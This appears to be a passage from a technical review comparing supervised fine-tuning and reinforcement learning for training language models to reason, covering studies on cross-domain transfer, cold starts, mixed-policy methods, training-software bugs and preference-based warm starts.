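The set-up also favoured RL in two ways. The demonstrations for the card game gave the card values and a finished formula but no written reasoning, and the RL model had up to five attempts at each puzzle, with a message from the checker after each failure. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts, RL improved the score under the new card values by 0.5 points with one attempt, 2.2 with three, 3.0 with five and 6.0 with ten. They also tried SFT on examples whose prompts contained earlier errors and checker messages, but the scores under the new rule still fell. They concluded that the cause is SFT itself, not the data. Ren and colleagues' results with long traces are evidence against such a general conclusion. For models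 that read images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for the cause in the supervised data and tries to close the gap by filtering it.

The RL model that did better had been through SFT first. Every RL run on this Llama model without a supervised stage failed, because the model rambled and the checker found no answer to reward. RL also failed when it started from a heavily over-trained SFT checkpoint, which got fewer than 1% of navigation steps right under the new directions. The experiment therefore supports using a moderate amount of SFT followed by RL rather than SFT alone, but it doesn't show that RL works better without SFT.

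### Mathematics training tested on other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did test new subjects. They compared more than 20 published reasoning models with their base models on three groups of benchmarks: mathematics, other reasoning (science, code, planning and medical exam questions), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage. To put all the models on one scale, they defined a *Transferability Index*. For each group $g$ of $n_g$ benchmarks, they average the relative gains over the base model and divide by the average for mathematics:

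$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b \in g} \left(\frac{m_b}{s_b} - 1\right), \qquad \text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_g}{\Delta_{\text{maths}}}.$$

Here $s_b$ is the base model's score on benchmark $b$ and $m_b$ is the trained model's. An index of 50 means the relative gain outside mathematics was half the gain within it, and a negative index means the model got worse outside mathematics. Models trained with RL had consistently higher indices than models trained with SFT, whatever their size or family, and the SFT models often had negative indices on tasks that need little reasoning.

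Published models differ in much besides the training method, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on Qwen3-14B-Base. One copy learned from Qwen3-32B's checked solutions to about 47,000 mathematics problems. Another went through direct RL on the same problems. Scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | Base model | SFT on long traces | Direct RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
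| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

RL on mathematics improved all eight of the other benchmarks, while SFT improved two and lowered six. Lost knowledge can't explain some of the SFT declines. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and a model that scored 2.3% must usually have failed to give an answer the grader could read.

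The index depends heavily on one benchmark. The RL model's relative gains on the other reasoning tasks are 0.35 on GPQA, 0.37 on LiveCodeBench, 5.11 on ACPBench and 0.07 on HeadQA. ACPBench accounts for 87% of the total, only because the base model began at 10.7%. The scores in the table and the rest of Huan and colleagues' mathematics results give an index of about 84 for RL and 86 for SFT, which puts SFT slightly ahead. They report 79.6 and 68.6, which don't follow from their scores. Without ACPBench, the indices would be 15 for RL and about zero for SFT.

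Dividing by the mathematics gain also inflates the index when that gain is small. Huan and colleagues trained another SFT copy on answers without long reasoning, and it learned very little mathematics. Its index for other reasoning is +741.5, nearly nine times that of the RL model, although it scored lower on three of the four benchmarks in that group. The individual scores are much safer to rely on than the index.

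Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between SFT and RL to how much each method changes the model. They compared next-token probabilities before and after training on a request for a resignation email. The SFT model ranked 158 tokens differently from the base model, and the RL model ranked 14 differently. Many of the 158 were words like "wait" and "alternatively", which illustrate how a habit from mathematics training can carry over into an email. Their measure of drift in the model's internal representations fits the scores less well. On tasks that need little reasoning, the drift was 38.2 for the SFT model and 36.9 for the RL model, yet their average scores were 21.1% and 53.2%.

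### Where the gains ran out

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found much less transfer from RL. They compared 18 open RL models with their starting models on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law and finance. On average, the RL models gained 2.9 points in the domains their RL training covered and lost 3.2 points elsewhere.

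Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Twelve of the 18 models got worse outside their RL domains, and 8 got worse within them. Some of these RL runs evidently did little good anywhere, and a run that didn't improve a model's mathematics is a poor test of whether gains in mathematics transfer to other domains.

The controlled part of the study is more useful. Hu and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and ran GRPO on 40,000 problems from one domain at a time:

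- After RL on mathematics, scores rose in mathematics and code and fell on knowledge-intensive questions.
- After RL on code, scores rose in code and fell significantly on knowledge-intensive questions.
- After RL on knowledge-intensive questions, scores rose in mathematics, stayed about level in code, and fell on knowledge-intensive questions themselves.

Hu and colleagues pooled all the benchmarks outside each model's training domain and found no significant improvement in any of the three models. With more mathematics training, the gap between the gains inside and outside mathematics grew and then levelled off.

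Their explanation is that RL transfers between domains with similar patterns of reasoning. To measure similarity, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve samples from every benchmark and GPT-4o label each step as planning, setting up, executing, verifying and so on. The mix of steps differed least between mathematics and code (divergence of 0.18), more between mathematics and knowledge-intensive questions (0.29), and most between code and knowledge-intensive questions (0.69).

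This fits the losses after mathematics and code RL. It can't explain why RL on knowledge-intensive questions helped mathematics, because the measure is the same in both directions. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning includes structured reasoning. A simpler explanation is that almost any RL raises mathematics scores. Yang, Wang and colleagues found that RL on science, logic or puzzles each added at least 18 points to mathematics scores.

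Hu and colleagues also report that their conclusion holds for a different starting model, but their results are less clear-cut. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics RL added 6.5 points in mathematics and a statistically significant 1.4 points outside it. With the distilled Qwen model, scores rose 3.1 points in mathematics and fell 1.8 points outside it. Hu and colleagues call these results consistent because the gap between the changes in and outside mathematics is about 5 points for both models. A developer would care more that one model got better outside mathematics and the other got worse.

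The starting model may also explain much of the disagreement with Huan and colleagues. Their RL began from a raw base model that had never learned to answer questions in a fixed form, so it could easily raise its scores in every subject by learning to do so. The distilled model in *Breaking Barriers* had already learned this from long supervised training on R1's traces, as had the starting points of 7 of the 18 published models. If this is right, a supervised cold start makes RL look worse at transfer because it has already taught the model part of what RL would otherwise add. The two experiments can't settle this, because they also differ in model size (14 billion parameters against 1.5 billion) and benchmarks.

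### The same mathematics, opposite effects

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave two starting models the same training. They ran 200 steps of GRPO on 48,000 of the mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had released, using Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. On 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, the two models moved in opposite directions. Some of these changes are under a point, but others are large:

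| Benchmark | Qwen: before → after RL | Gemma: before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Science | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

The "IT" in Gemma's name stands for instruction-tuned, so Gemma had already been through supervised training and Qwen had not. On ACPBench and MC-TACO, Gemma began far ahead and the two finished within five points of each other, so their different gains seem to reflect their starting points more than what each model learned from mathematics. Gemma also improved little at mathematics itself, with its AIME 2024 score rising from 25.9% to 28.4%, while Qwen's rose from 14.3% to 33.1%.

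A model can lose points after RL even when it still has the skill being tested. For example, one ToolUse question is a request for five facts about axolotls. Before RL, Qwen wrote only the one correct tool call. After RL, it wrote the same call but then asked for the tool's output, invented further exchanges and repeated the call, so the grader marked the answer wrong.

Refusals also weakened after mathematics RL, as they did after Ren and colleagues' mathematics SFT. On WildGuardTest, which checks whether a model refuses the right requests, Qwen's score fell from 74.0% to 66.3% and Gemma's from 77.1% to 75.9%. With mathematics SFT instead, the scores were much lower, at 24.5% for Qwen and 48.9% for Gemma.

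Cheng and colleagues found that SFT lowered Gemma's score on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and Qwen's on 10 of them. They suspect that the demonstrations, which came from Qwen3-32B, suit a Qwen model better. Zhang and colleagues blame a similar mismatch between teacher and student for poor RL results. But some of the SFT scores can hardly measure ability, since both models scored exactly 0.0% on Science and on HaluEval. Cheng and colleagues cut off Science responses at 4,096 tokens, and a model trained on long traces can easily reach that limit before it answers.

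Even so, SFT beat RL on one difficult benchmark outside mathematics. Qwen scored 56.1% on GPQA-Diamond after SFT, 47.3% after mathematics RL, and 49.7% after RL on mathematics with some added code. Three teams have now trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics with each method, which allows a rough check. The changes in points are:

| Training on mathematics | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
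|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Huan and colleagues | +39.0 | −7.8 | +13.3 | −26.9 |
| SFT, Cheng and colleagues | +48.7 | −10.6 | +13.7 | −44.2 |
| SFT for eight passes, Ren and colleagues | +51.3 | +17.6 | +19.2 | +4.7 |
| RL, Huan and colleagues | +42.7 | +10.9 | +15.1 | +0.8 |
| RL, Cheng and colleagues | +18.8 | +5.9 | +4.9 | −6.6 |
| RL, Ren and colleagues | +5.0 | +6.5 | +7.1 | about +5 |

GPQA scores rose in all six runs, and by more after SFT than after RL for two of the three teams. Code scores improved after every RL run. After SFT, code and instruction following improved only in the run with eight passes over the training data. Cheng and colleagues stopped after 117 updates, and their low scores resemble the early dip that Ren and colleagues recorded, though the training settings differ. The RL runs also vary widely. Cheng and colleagues used the same base model and nearly the same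 problems as Huan and colleagues but got less than half the gain on AIME. A single run of either method is therefore weak evidence about the method.

Mathematics RL can have an effect that shows up only when a model gets many attempts at each problem. On BoxNet, a logic benchmark that neither model had trained on, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@16 from 17.9% to 28.7%. Gemma's pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but its pass@16 rose from 12.8% to 19.2%. Later RL on logic with 16 answers per puzzle would therefore have a correct answer to reinforce on more of the puzzles. This is the first direct support for the "latent" benefit that Pang and colleagues inferred from logic scores that stayed near zero until joint RL.

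### Which strategies survive training

To explain such mixed results, Cheng and colleagues studied how RL on mathematics changes the methods Qwen uses in its answers. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after RL, and had a language model group the answers by method. The answers to each question used an average of 3.24 methods before RL and 2.66 after. On one programming question, eight of the earlier answers used a binary search over a sorted list, six compared pairs in nested loops and two sorted the positions. After RL, all 16 used the binary search.

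About 13% of the answers after RL used a method that none of the 16 earlier answers had used. Those methods need not be new to the model, because if the base model uses a method 5% of the time, a sample of 16 answers will miss it 44% of the time.

Their mathematical model treats an answer as two choices. The language model first picks a strategy $z$ from a fixed list, with probability $\pi_0(z \mid x')$ for a question $x'$ before training, and then carries it out. Each strategy can solve some questions and not others. For a question $x'$ from an untrained domain, the support that training gives to a strategy is

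$$\text{support}(z) = \sum_i c(x', x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[z \text{ can solve } x_i],$$

where $x_i$ are the training questions, the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the strategy works and 0 if not, and $c(x', x_i)$ measures how much $x'$ resembles $x_i$ in the model's internal features. Let $S$ be the set of strategies with the most support and $V$ the set of strategies that would solve $x'$. If RL runs to its limit, with only a vanishing penalty for drifting from the starting model, the chance of picking a strategy that works becomes

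$$P_{\text{RL}} = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap V)}{\pi_0(S)}.$$

RL removes every strategy outside $S$ but keeps the relative proportions of those inside it, because it rewards all strategies that reach a correct answer equally. If one strategy in $S$ was three times as likely as another before RL, it is still three times as likely afterwards.

In SFT, unlike in RL, a strategy gets credit only for the training questions whose demonstrations used it, even if it would also have solved others. In the limit, the model keeps only the demonstrated strategies with the most credit. If those work on a new question, the chance of success rises towards 1, and if none do, it falls to 0. Cheng and colleagues conclude that SFT is more likely than RL to cause severe forgetting and depends much more on the teacher.

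Suppose a model can use algebra, verifying candidate answers, or systematic search, and always carries out its chosen strategy correctly. Before RL, it chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so it succeeds half the time on a question outside mathematics that needs verifying or search. RL on mathematics rewards algebra and verifying equally but not search, so it removes search and leaves algebra and verifying in the ratio 5 to 1. Success on the question outside mathematics then falls to $0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1) \approx 0.17$.

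A cold start could change the ratio. Cheng and colleagues do not analyse SFT followed by RL, so applying their formula to it is an inference, which treats the shares after a short supervised stage as the new starting shares:

| Before mathematics RL | Algebra | Verifying | Search | Success before RL | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cold start | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Cold start on traces that verify | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
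| Cold start on plain algebra | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.13 |

Mathematics RL lowers the score in every row, but by much less after a cold start that encourages verifying. The final score depends only on the ratio of verifying to algebra, because RL removes search whatever its initial share. A cold start therefore helps if it raises that ratio and hurts if it lowers it. This would explain why demonstrations with long, self-checking traces transfer better than short solutions to the same problems. It also means that the score on the new domain right after SFT can be misleading, since a cold start that raised only the share of search would improve the score before RL but not after it.

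Shrestha and colleagues' puzzle warm-up offers a partial test, because they measured scores before and after RL in subjects the model was not trained on, with and without a cold start. The warm-up protected the MATH score during RL on code, the same pattern as in the first two rows, but did not protect the code score during RL on mathematics. The formula allows for both outcomes, which is its main weakness. Cheng and colleagues never measure which strategies belong to $S$ or $V$ for a real benchmark, so the theory can explain a gain or a loss afterwards but has not yet predicted one.

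The example also rests on strong simplifications. The list of strategies is fixed, so training can't teach the model a new one, and the result describes a limit that training runs of a few hundred steps may not approach. The formula gives a score directly only if the model carries out each strategy perfectly. In practice, a cold start may help mostly by making the model better at carrying out a strategy or at finishing its answers, both of which the example leaves out.

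### Training a model to disprove theorems

A study of counterexample generation gives some support to the view that RL is the stage whose gains transfer. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, took theorems from undergraduate algebra and analysis, removed one hypothesis from each, and kept the statements that became false. The model must write a Python expression for an object that meets the remaining hypotheses but violates the conclusion, and a program written for that theorem checks it.

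They trained Qwen3-4B with SFT on 1,000 examples and then with GRPO on about 3,500 conjectures. On 201 held-out conjectures, the success rate was 30% before training, 35% after SFT (a gain within the noise) and 50% after RL. They then gave the model ordinary mathematics benchmarks that it had not trained on. The trained models' scores are averages over four runs with different random seeds, in per cent:

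| Benchmark | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 83 | 82 | 88 |
| MATH-500 | 13 | 55 | 65 |
| College mathematics (from MMLU) | 34 | 54 | 72 |
| AIME 2024 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

Zouak and colleagues conclude that the transfer came with RL rather than SFT. The GSM8K results support this most clearly, because the untrained model already formatted its answers correctly, SFT added nothing and RL added about 6 points. On MATH-500, SFT accounted for 42 of the 52 points gained. They attribute much of that gain to the answer format, and a model that solves 83% of school problems surely had more ability than 13% on MATH-500 suggests. RL still added 10 points after SFT had fixed the format. However, all four benchmarks are mathematics, so the study shows transfer to new tasks within a subject but does not test transfer to code or science.

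SFT also clearly damaged the model's ability to recognise true theorems. Zouak and colleagues tested the models on 347 of them. With the same style of prompt as in training, the untrained model recognised 27% as true, and the SFT model recognised none in any of the four runs. It had been trained only on false statements and offered a "counterexample" to every theorem. For example, given a true theorem about limits of continuous functions, it proposed the sequence $f_n(x) = x^n$ on the interval from 0 to 1. This is the textbook case of continuous functions with a discontinuous limit, but it doesn't meet the theorem's convergence assumptions.

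RL repaired this, although its training data also contained only false statements. Recognition of true theorems rose to 66% with a simple reward for objects that violate the conclusion, but to only 33% with partial credit for meeting some of the hypotheses, even though the two models were about equally good at finding counterexamples. Declining to answer scores no lower than a wrong object under the simple reward, but under partial credit a wrong object can earn points and declining loses some, so the model learns to keep guessing. The model declined on 10% of the false conjectures after RL with the simple reward, on 2% after RL with partial credit, and never after SFT.

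Gemma-3-4B showed the same drop after SFT and recovery after RL. When asked directly whether a theorem was true, it correctly identified 49% of the true ones before training, 1% after SFT, and 59% after RL with the simple reward. Zouak and colleagues did not run RL without the supervised stage, so direct RL might have produced the same transfer without the drop.

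## Leaving out or replacing the supervised stage

Developers who worry that demonstrations will damage a model can leave them out and start with RL. The main argument for direct RL is that SFT makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves RL less variety to select from. The loss of plasticity after long SFT is the extreme case of this problem. Direct RL worked for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had a very strong base model, but it has stalled on tasks that the starting model never solved. Most base models are somewhere between these two cases.

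### Short demonstrations lower the ceiling

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, ran GRPO directly on ten open base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 8,000 mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. All ten models improved. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.9% to 61.9% for Qwen2.5-32B, from 27.6% to 49.6% for Mistral-Small-24B, and from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

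Among the weaker models, training collapsed for Mistral-7B when the problems were too hard, and for Llama-3.1-8B when Zeng and colleagues penalised answers outside a prescribed box.

They then tested SFT on short solutions, the usual preparation for RL before DeepSeek-R1. They trained Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 of these solutions for either 100 or 500 steps, then applied the same RL. Both versions began RL well ahead of the base model but finished behind it, with shorter answers, and the 500-step version finished further behind. Under direct RL, the share of answers to olympiad problems in which the model checked a result or backtracked rose from almost none to about half. These habits never became as common after SFT.

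The curves come from one model, tested only on mathematics. They are also weak evidence about a cold start on long traces, because the demonstrations contained no checking or revising to imitate. Kang and colleagues likewise found that the shortest traces prepared models poorly for RL. Zeng and colleagues themselves suggest long traces as a possible remedy.

### Teacher answers that drop out of training

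In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue against a separate supervised stage even when good demonstrations are available. They adapt models to medicine with OnePO, a method that includes a teacher's answers in RL training and removes them once the model can match them.

Putting a teacher's answer into a GRPO group does not work well by itself. Suppose the model gives a token in that answer a probability of 0.001. GRPO's limit on each update lets the probability rise to only about 0.00128. Replacing the old probability in the ratio with a constant lifts that limit, but then the push on the token shrinks in proportion to its probability, to a thousandth of what SFT would apply. The tokens that the model most needs to learn get the weakest signal. For a token with probability $\pi$ in a good teacher answer, OnePO therefore uses

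$$\frac{\pi}{\max(\pi_{\text{old}},\, 0.1)} \times \frac{0.1}{\bar{\pi}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability before the update and $\bar{\pi}$ is the current value of $\pi$, treated as a constant. The first factor lets the token rise to about 0.128 before the limit applies. The second restores the push to the strength it would have in SFT, scaled by how good the answer is. Once a token's probability exceeds 0.1, both corrections disappear and ordinary GRPO takes over.

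A teacher's answer enters the group only if it earns a higher reward than all eight of the model's own answers. On a multiple-choice question with a reward of 1 or 0, this happens only when all eight are wrong and the teacher's is right, so the group then contains both right and wrong answers. As the model improves, such cases become rare, and nearly all the teacher's answers are left out.

Chen, Xie and colleagues illustrate the problem with SFT using an invented drug, AHA-Medicine. The teacher's answers describe it as the most powerful medicine of 2026 and never mention that it is fictitious. The model earned half the reward for repeating this claim and the full reward for recognising that the drug is fictitious. When trained with RL after SFT, the model stayed at half the reward, while with OnePO it reached the full reward. The test uses a single question, so it shows that imitating a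 teacher can keep a model from finding the better answer, but not how often this happens.

The main comparison starts from Qwen3-8B-Base and uses 20,000 medical questions, half multiple-choice and half open-ended. A language model marks the open-ended answers against a list of criteria. SFT and OnePO learned from the same DeepSeek-V3.2 answers. Scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | Base model | Direct RL | SFT, then RL | OnePO |
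|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (open-ended) | 22.1 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 67.2 |
| HealthBench Hard (open-ended) | 0.0 | 25.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Medbullets (multiple-choice) | 30.7 | 48.1 | 63.5 | 65.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 41.2 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| MedXpertQA | 11.7 | 20.0 | 22.5 | 25.9 |

OnePO beat SFT followed by RL on every benchmark, by 1.7 to 3.8 points, and did so again with GPT-5 Chat as the teacher. SFT followed by RL also beat direct RL on every benchmark, and on four of the five this margin was larger than OnePO's lead over SFT followed by RL. On Medbullets, SFT followed by RL scored 15.4 points above direct RL, and OnePO scored 17.1 points above it. "RL-only" is therefore a slightly misleading label for OnePO, because it drops the supervised stage but keeps the demonstrations, and most of the benefit comes from the demonstrations.

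Teacher answers can also lower performance if they are used badly in RL. In tests with GPT-5 Chat as the teacher, removing any one of OnePO's three mechanisms left the model scoring below direct RL on HealthBench. Without the rule that removes teacher answers, the model scored 52.7%, close to the teacher's own 51.9%.

Chen, Xie and colleagues also tested the models on two untrained domains:

| Benchmark | Direct RL | SFT only | SFT, then RL | OnePO |
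|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 37.7 | 55.3 | 48.8 | 54.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.8 | 91.8 | 89.7 | 92.3 |

Direct RL scored lowest on both. Ren and colleagues measured 54.8% on IFEval for the same base model, so RL on medicine probably reduced the model's ability to follow instructions, although the test settings may differ. RL after SFT also lowered both scores. These results are a counterexample to the idea that RL preserves general ability and SFT destroys it.

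The larger models that give the paper its title are weaker evidence for leaving out SFT. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 71.4% on HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' work, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But its training started from Qwen3.8-27B, which had very probably been through supervised training already, because it scored 84.8% on MMLU-Pro's medical questions, twice the score of Qwen3-8B-Base.

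### Mixed methods and a faulty baseline

OnePO follows a series of *mixed-policy* methods, which train on the model's own answers and a teacher's answers in one stage:

- LUFFY adds teacher traces to GRPO groups.
- ReLIFT alternates between RL and SFT on the problems that the model could not solve.
- SRFT applies both losses to every batch and adjusts their balance.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of a demonstration and lets it write the rest.
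- HPT uses SFT on a question if every attempt fails and GRPO otherwise.

Papers introducing mixed-policy methods reported that these outperformed SFT followed by RL. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of that advantage to errors in the software used to train the SFT baselines, in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*.

The more serious error was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. A large batch often doesn't fit in memory, so the software splits it into small pieces, adds up their gradients and then updates the model. When the part of the program that updates the model ran in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor, DeepSpeed used only the gradient of the first piece and silently discarded the rest.

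The other error was that several frameworks averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results, when SFT should average it over all tokens. This gave short examples too much weight. If one piece has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0 and another has 900 tokens with a mean loss of 0.2, the correct average is 0.28, but these frameworks would compute 0.6.

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without these errors. Its average score on six benchmarks was 48.3% with both errors, 49.1% with only the averaging fixed, 53.4% with only the optimizer fixed, and 54.0% with both fixed. A separate framework without either error gave 53.8%. The mixed methods ran without DeepSpeed, so the optimizer error lowered only the scores of the method they were compared with. The SRFT comparison had a different problem. Its SFT baseline used a learning rate ten times lower than the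 others used. With the better rate, SRFT's lead over SFT alone shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

The corrected comparison is below. Every method trained only on mathematics, so ARC-Challenge, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which make up the last column, are untrained domains. Scores in per cent:

| Training | Mathematics (six benchmarks) | Other subjects (three benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 |
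| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| ReLIFT (rerun by Limozin and colleagues) | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 |

SFT followed by RL scores higher than SRFT on mathematics, but SRFT scores 2.6 points higher on the other subjects. That lead is based on a single published result, while the scores for SFT followed by RL average three runs. Still, the claim in the paper's title holds only for mathematics. On GPQA, the model scored 24.6% after SFT, about the same as guessing, and 40.6% after RL. RL probably taught the model to finish its answers or state them readably, in addition to any science.

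The order of training mattered far more on Llama-3.1-8B, which was pretrained on less mathematics. SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 21.5% for the best mixed method. After SFT, about 60% of answers were correct when RL began, while the mixed methods started near zero and never exceeded 30%. A separate supervised stage evidently prepares a weak model for RL much faster than occasional demonstrations do.

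These results don't establish that mixing is useless. Limozin and colleagues point out that nobody has added a mixed stage after a properly trained supervised one. Their main comparison also has no direct-RL model, so it is evidence that a cold start beats several substitutes, but it doesn't test whether a cold start beats having no supervised stage at all.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, warn that when training alternates between SFT and RL, SFT can overwrite what the model learned from RL. Like the ACLArena team, they found that SFT changes a model's parameters much more than RL does. They also found that the model's performance depends more on the changes from RL. Undoing a random half of those changes lowered the average score from 35.5% to 29.9%, while undoing a random half of the changes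 from SFT lowered it only from 29.3% to 28.4%. Their method, MIFO, alternates the two but, during SFT, freezes the parameters that RL changed most.

### Critiques instead of expert demonstrations

A supervised stage can also remain in place and teach something else. A team from Capital One and the University of Wisconsin–Madison did this in *Beyond Corrected Actions*. Their method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), starts from the small model's own mistakes:

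1. The small model attempts each task, such as changing a customer's flight.
2. A stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, reviews every step with access to the reference solution. For each wrong step it writes a critique and a corrected action.
3. The training example keeps the wrong step and adds a message that it was wrong. The small model learns to write the critique and then the corrected action. Its correct steps stay in the data at a tenth of the weight.

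CAFT beat training on the corrected actions alone by an average of 8.4 points across four models and two benchmarks. A version trained only on critiques never saw the right action for any of its mistakes, but it still beat a version trained only on corrections by 5 points.

Expert demonstrations were much less reliable. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, three small models trained to imitate Gemma 4 31B scored 15% to 19%, down from 24% to 43% before training. They had copied the expert's searching but not its decisions about when to buy, so they kept searching until their turns ran out.

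The team tested CAFT as preparation for RL on one model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, with 300 steps of GRPO on airline and retail customer service. On held-out tasks, the model with the critique warm start finished about 5 points ahead of both the model with no warm start and the one warm-started on expert demonstrations. It needed only 60 steps to match the best score of the model with no warm start.

Before RL, the same model scored 47.8% on held-out tasks with no extra training, 53.3% after training on expert demonstrations and 60.3% after CAFT. RL erased the 5.5-point lead from the demonstrations and cut CAFT's lead from 12.5 points to about 5, much as it narrowed the lead of Shrestha and colleagues' puzzle-trained model. The held-out set has 60 tasks, so 5 points is three tasks, and with only one run of each version, that lead could be luck. CAFT also needs tasks with known solutions. The three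 smaller models scored 7.5 points lower on average when trained on critiques written without the reference information.

### Preference pairs for models that read images

*Metis-SPECS* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) teaches only the form of an answer before RL. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. The training data are 9,000 pairs of correct answers. Both answers in a pair address the same question, but only one uses the required tags around the reasoning and the result. A model trained in an earlier round of direct RL writes the tagged answers.

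The model learns from the pairs by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ sets how strongly the model reacts to a difference, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes likelier relative to the rejected one. Because both answers are correct, the model has little to learn from the pair except the format. Chen, Shi and colleagues add an ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer to keep the model from drifting.

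After RL, the model with a cold start on preference pairs averaged 50.0% on five benchmarks, and the model with an SFT cold start averaged 47.7%. The scores listed for direct RL average 47.9%. The SFT cold start therefore added nothing, while the preference pairs added about 2 points but required an extra round of RL to produce the data.

They advertise larger gains "over strong baselines", including 12.2 points on MathVista, but that figure is the gain over the model before any training. The best rival in their tables scored 73.6% on MathVista, compared with their 75.9%. They ran both the SFT baseline and the DPO training in LlamaFactory, one of the frameworks in which Limozin and colleagues found the averaging error. It is therefore hard to say which version the error would have hurt more.

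*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025), from a group led by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supports ordinary SFT more strongly. The group trained two sizes of the same model family on 50,000 questions about charts, science and geometry. The average scores on four benchmarks of mathematics with images were:

| Model | Untrained | SFT only | Direct RL | SFT, then RL |
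|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 40.0 | 49.5 | 48.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.5 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 55.7 |

The cold start added 2 points over direct RL on the smaller, 3B model and about half a point on the larger one. The 3B model's gain depended on good demonstrations. When it first learned from solutions with wrong answers, it finished RL at 48.3%, slightly below direct RL. When the demonstrations imitated self-correction by joining a wrong solution to a right one with a sentence that began "Wait", it finished at 48.7%, no better than direct RL.

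Modifying the SFT loss is a smaller change than any of these. *PriFT* (2026) compares three versions of SFT before RL on two Qwen models. Ordinary SFT started with a lower score than a variant called DFT but gained more from RL. The third version, PriFT, keeps the model closer to its pretrained state than DFT does and gave the best overall results after RL. This result, like PEAR's, supports a cold start that the model can still move away from.

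### What developers of open-weight models do

Most of the 2026 technical reports on open-weight models still describe a supervised stage, but usually a broad one. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang and colleagues combined mathematics, code, science, tool use, conversation, creative writing and safety in a single SFT stage. Results were best after about one and a half passes through the data, which is consistent with other studies in which a moderate amount of SFT before RL worked best. *Motif 3* (2026) was likewise trained from the pretrained checkpoint on changing mixtures of data that included complete tool-use sessions. Its developers also ran a preliminary SFT model to find the decisions at which it tended to fail, and used those decisions to build data for the final model.

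*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) presents SFT as a prerequisite for RL because SFT teaches basic reasoning skills that RL then combines. The model's developers also added successful answers from early RL runs to the SFT data, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero's traces.

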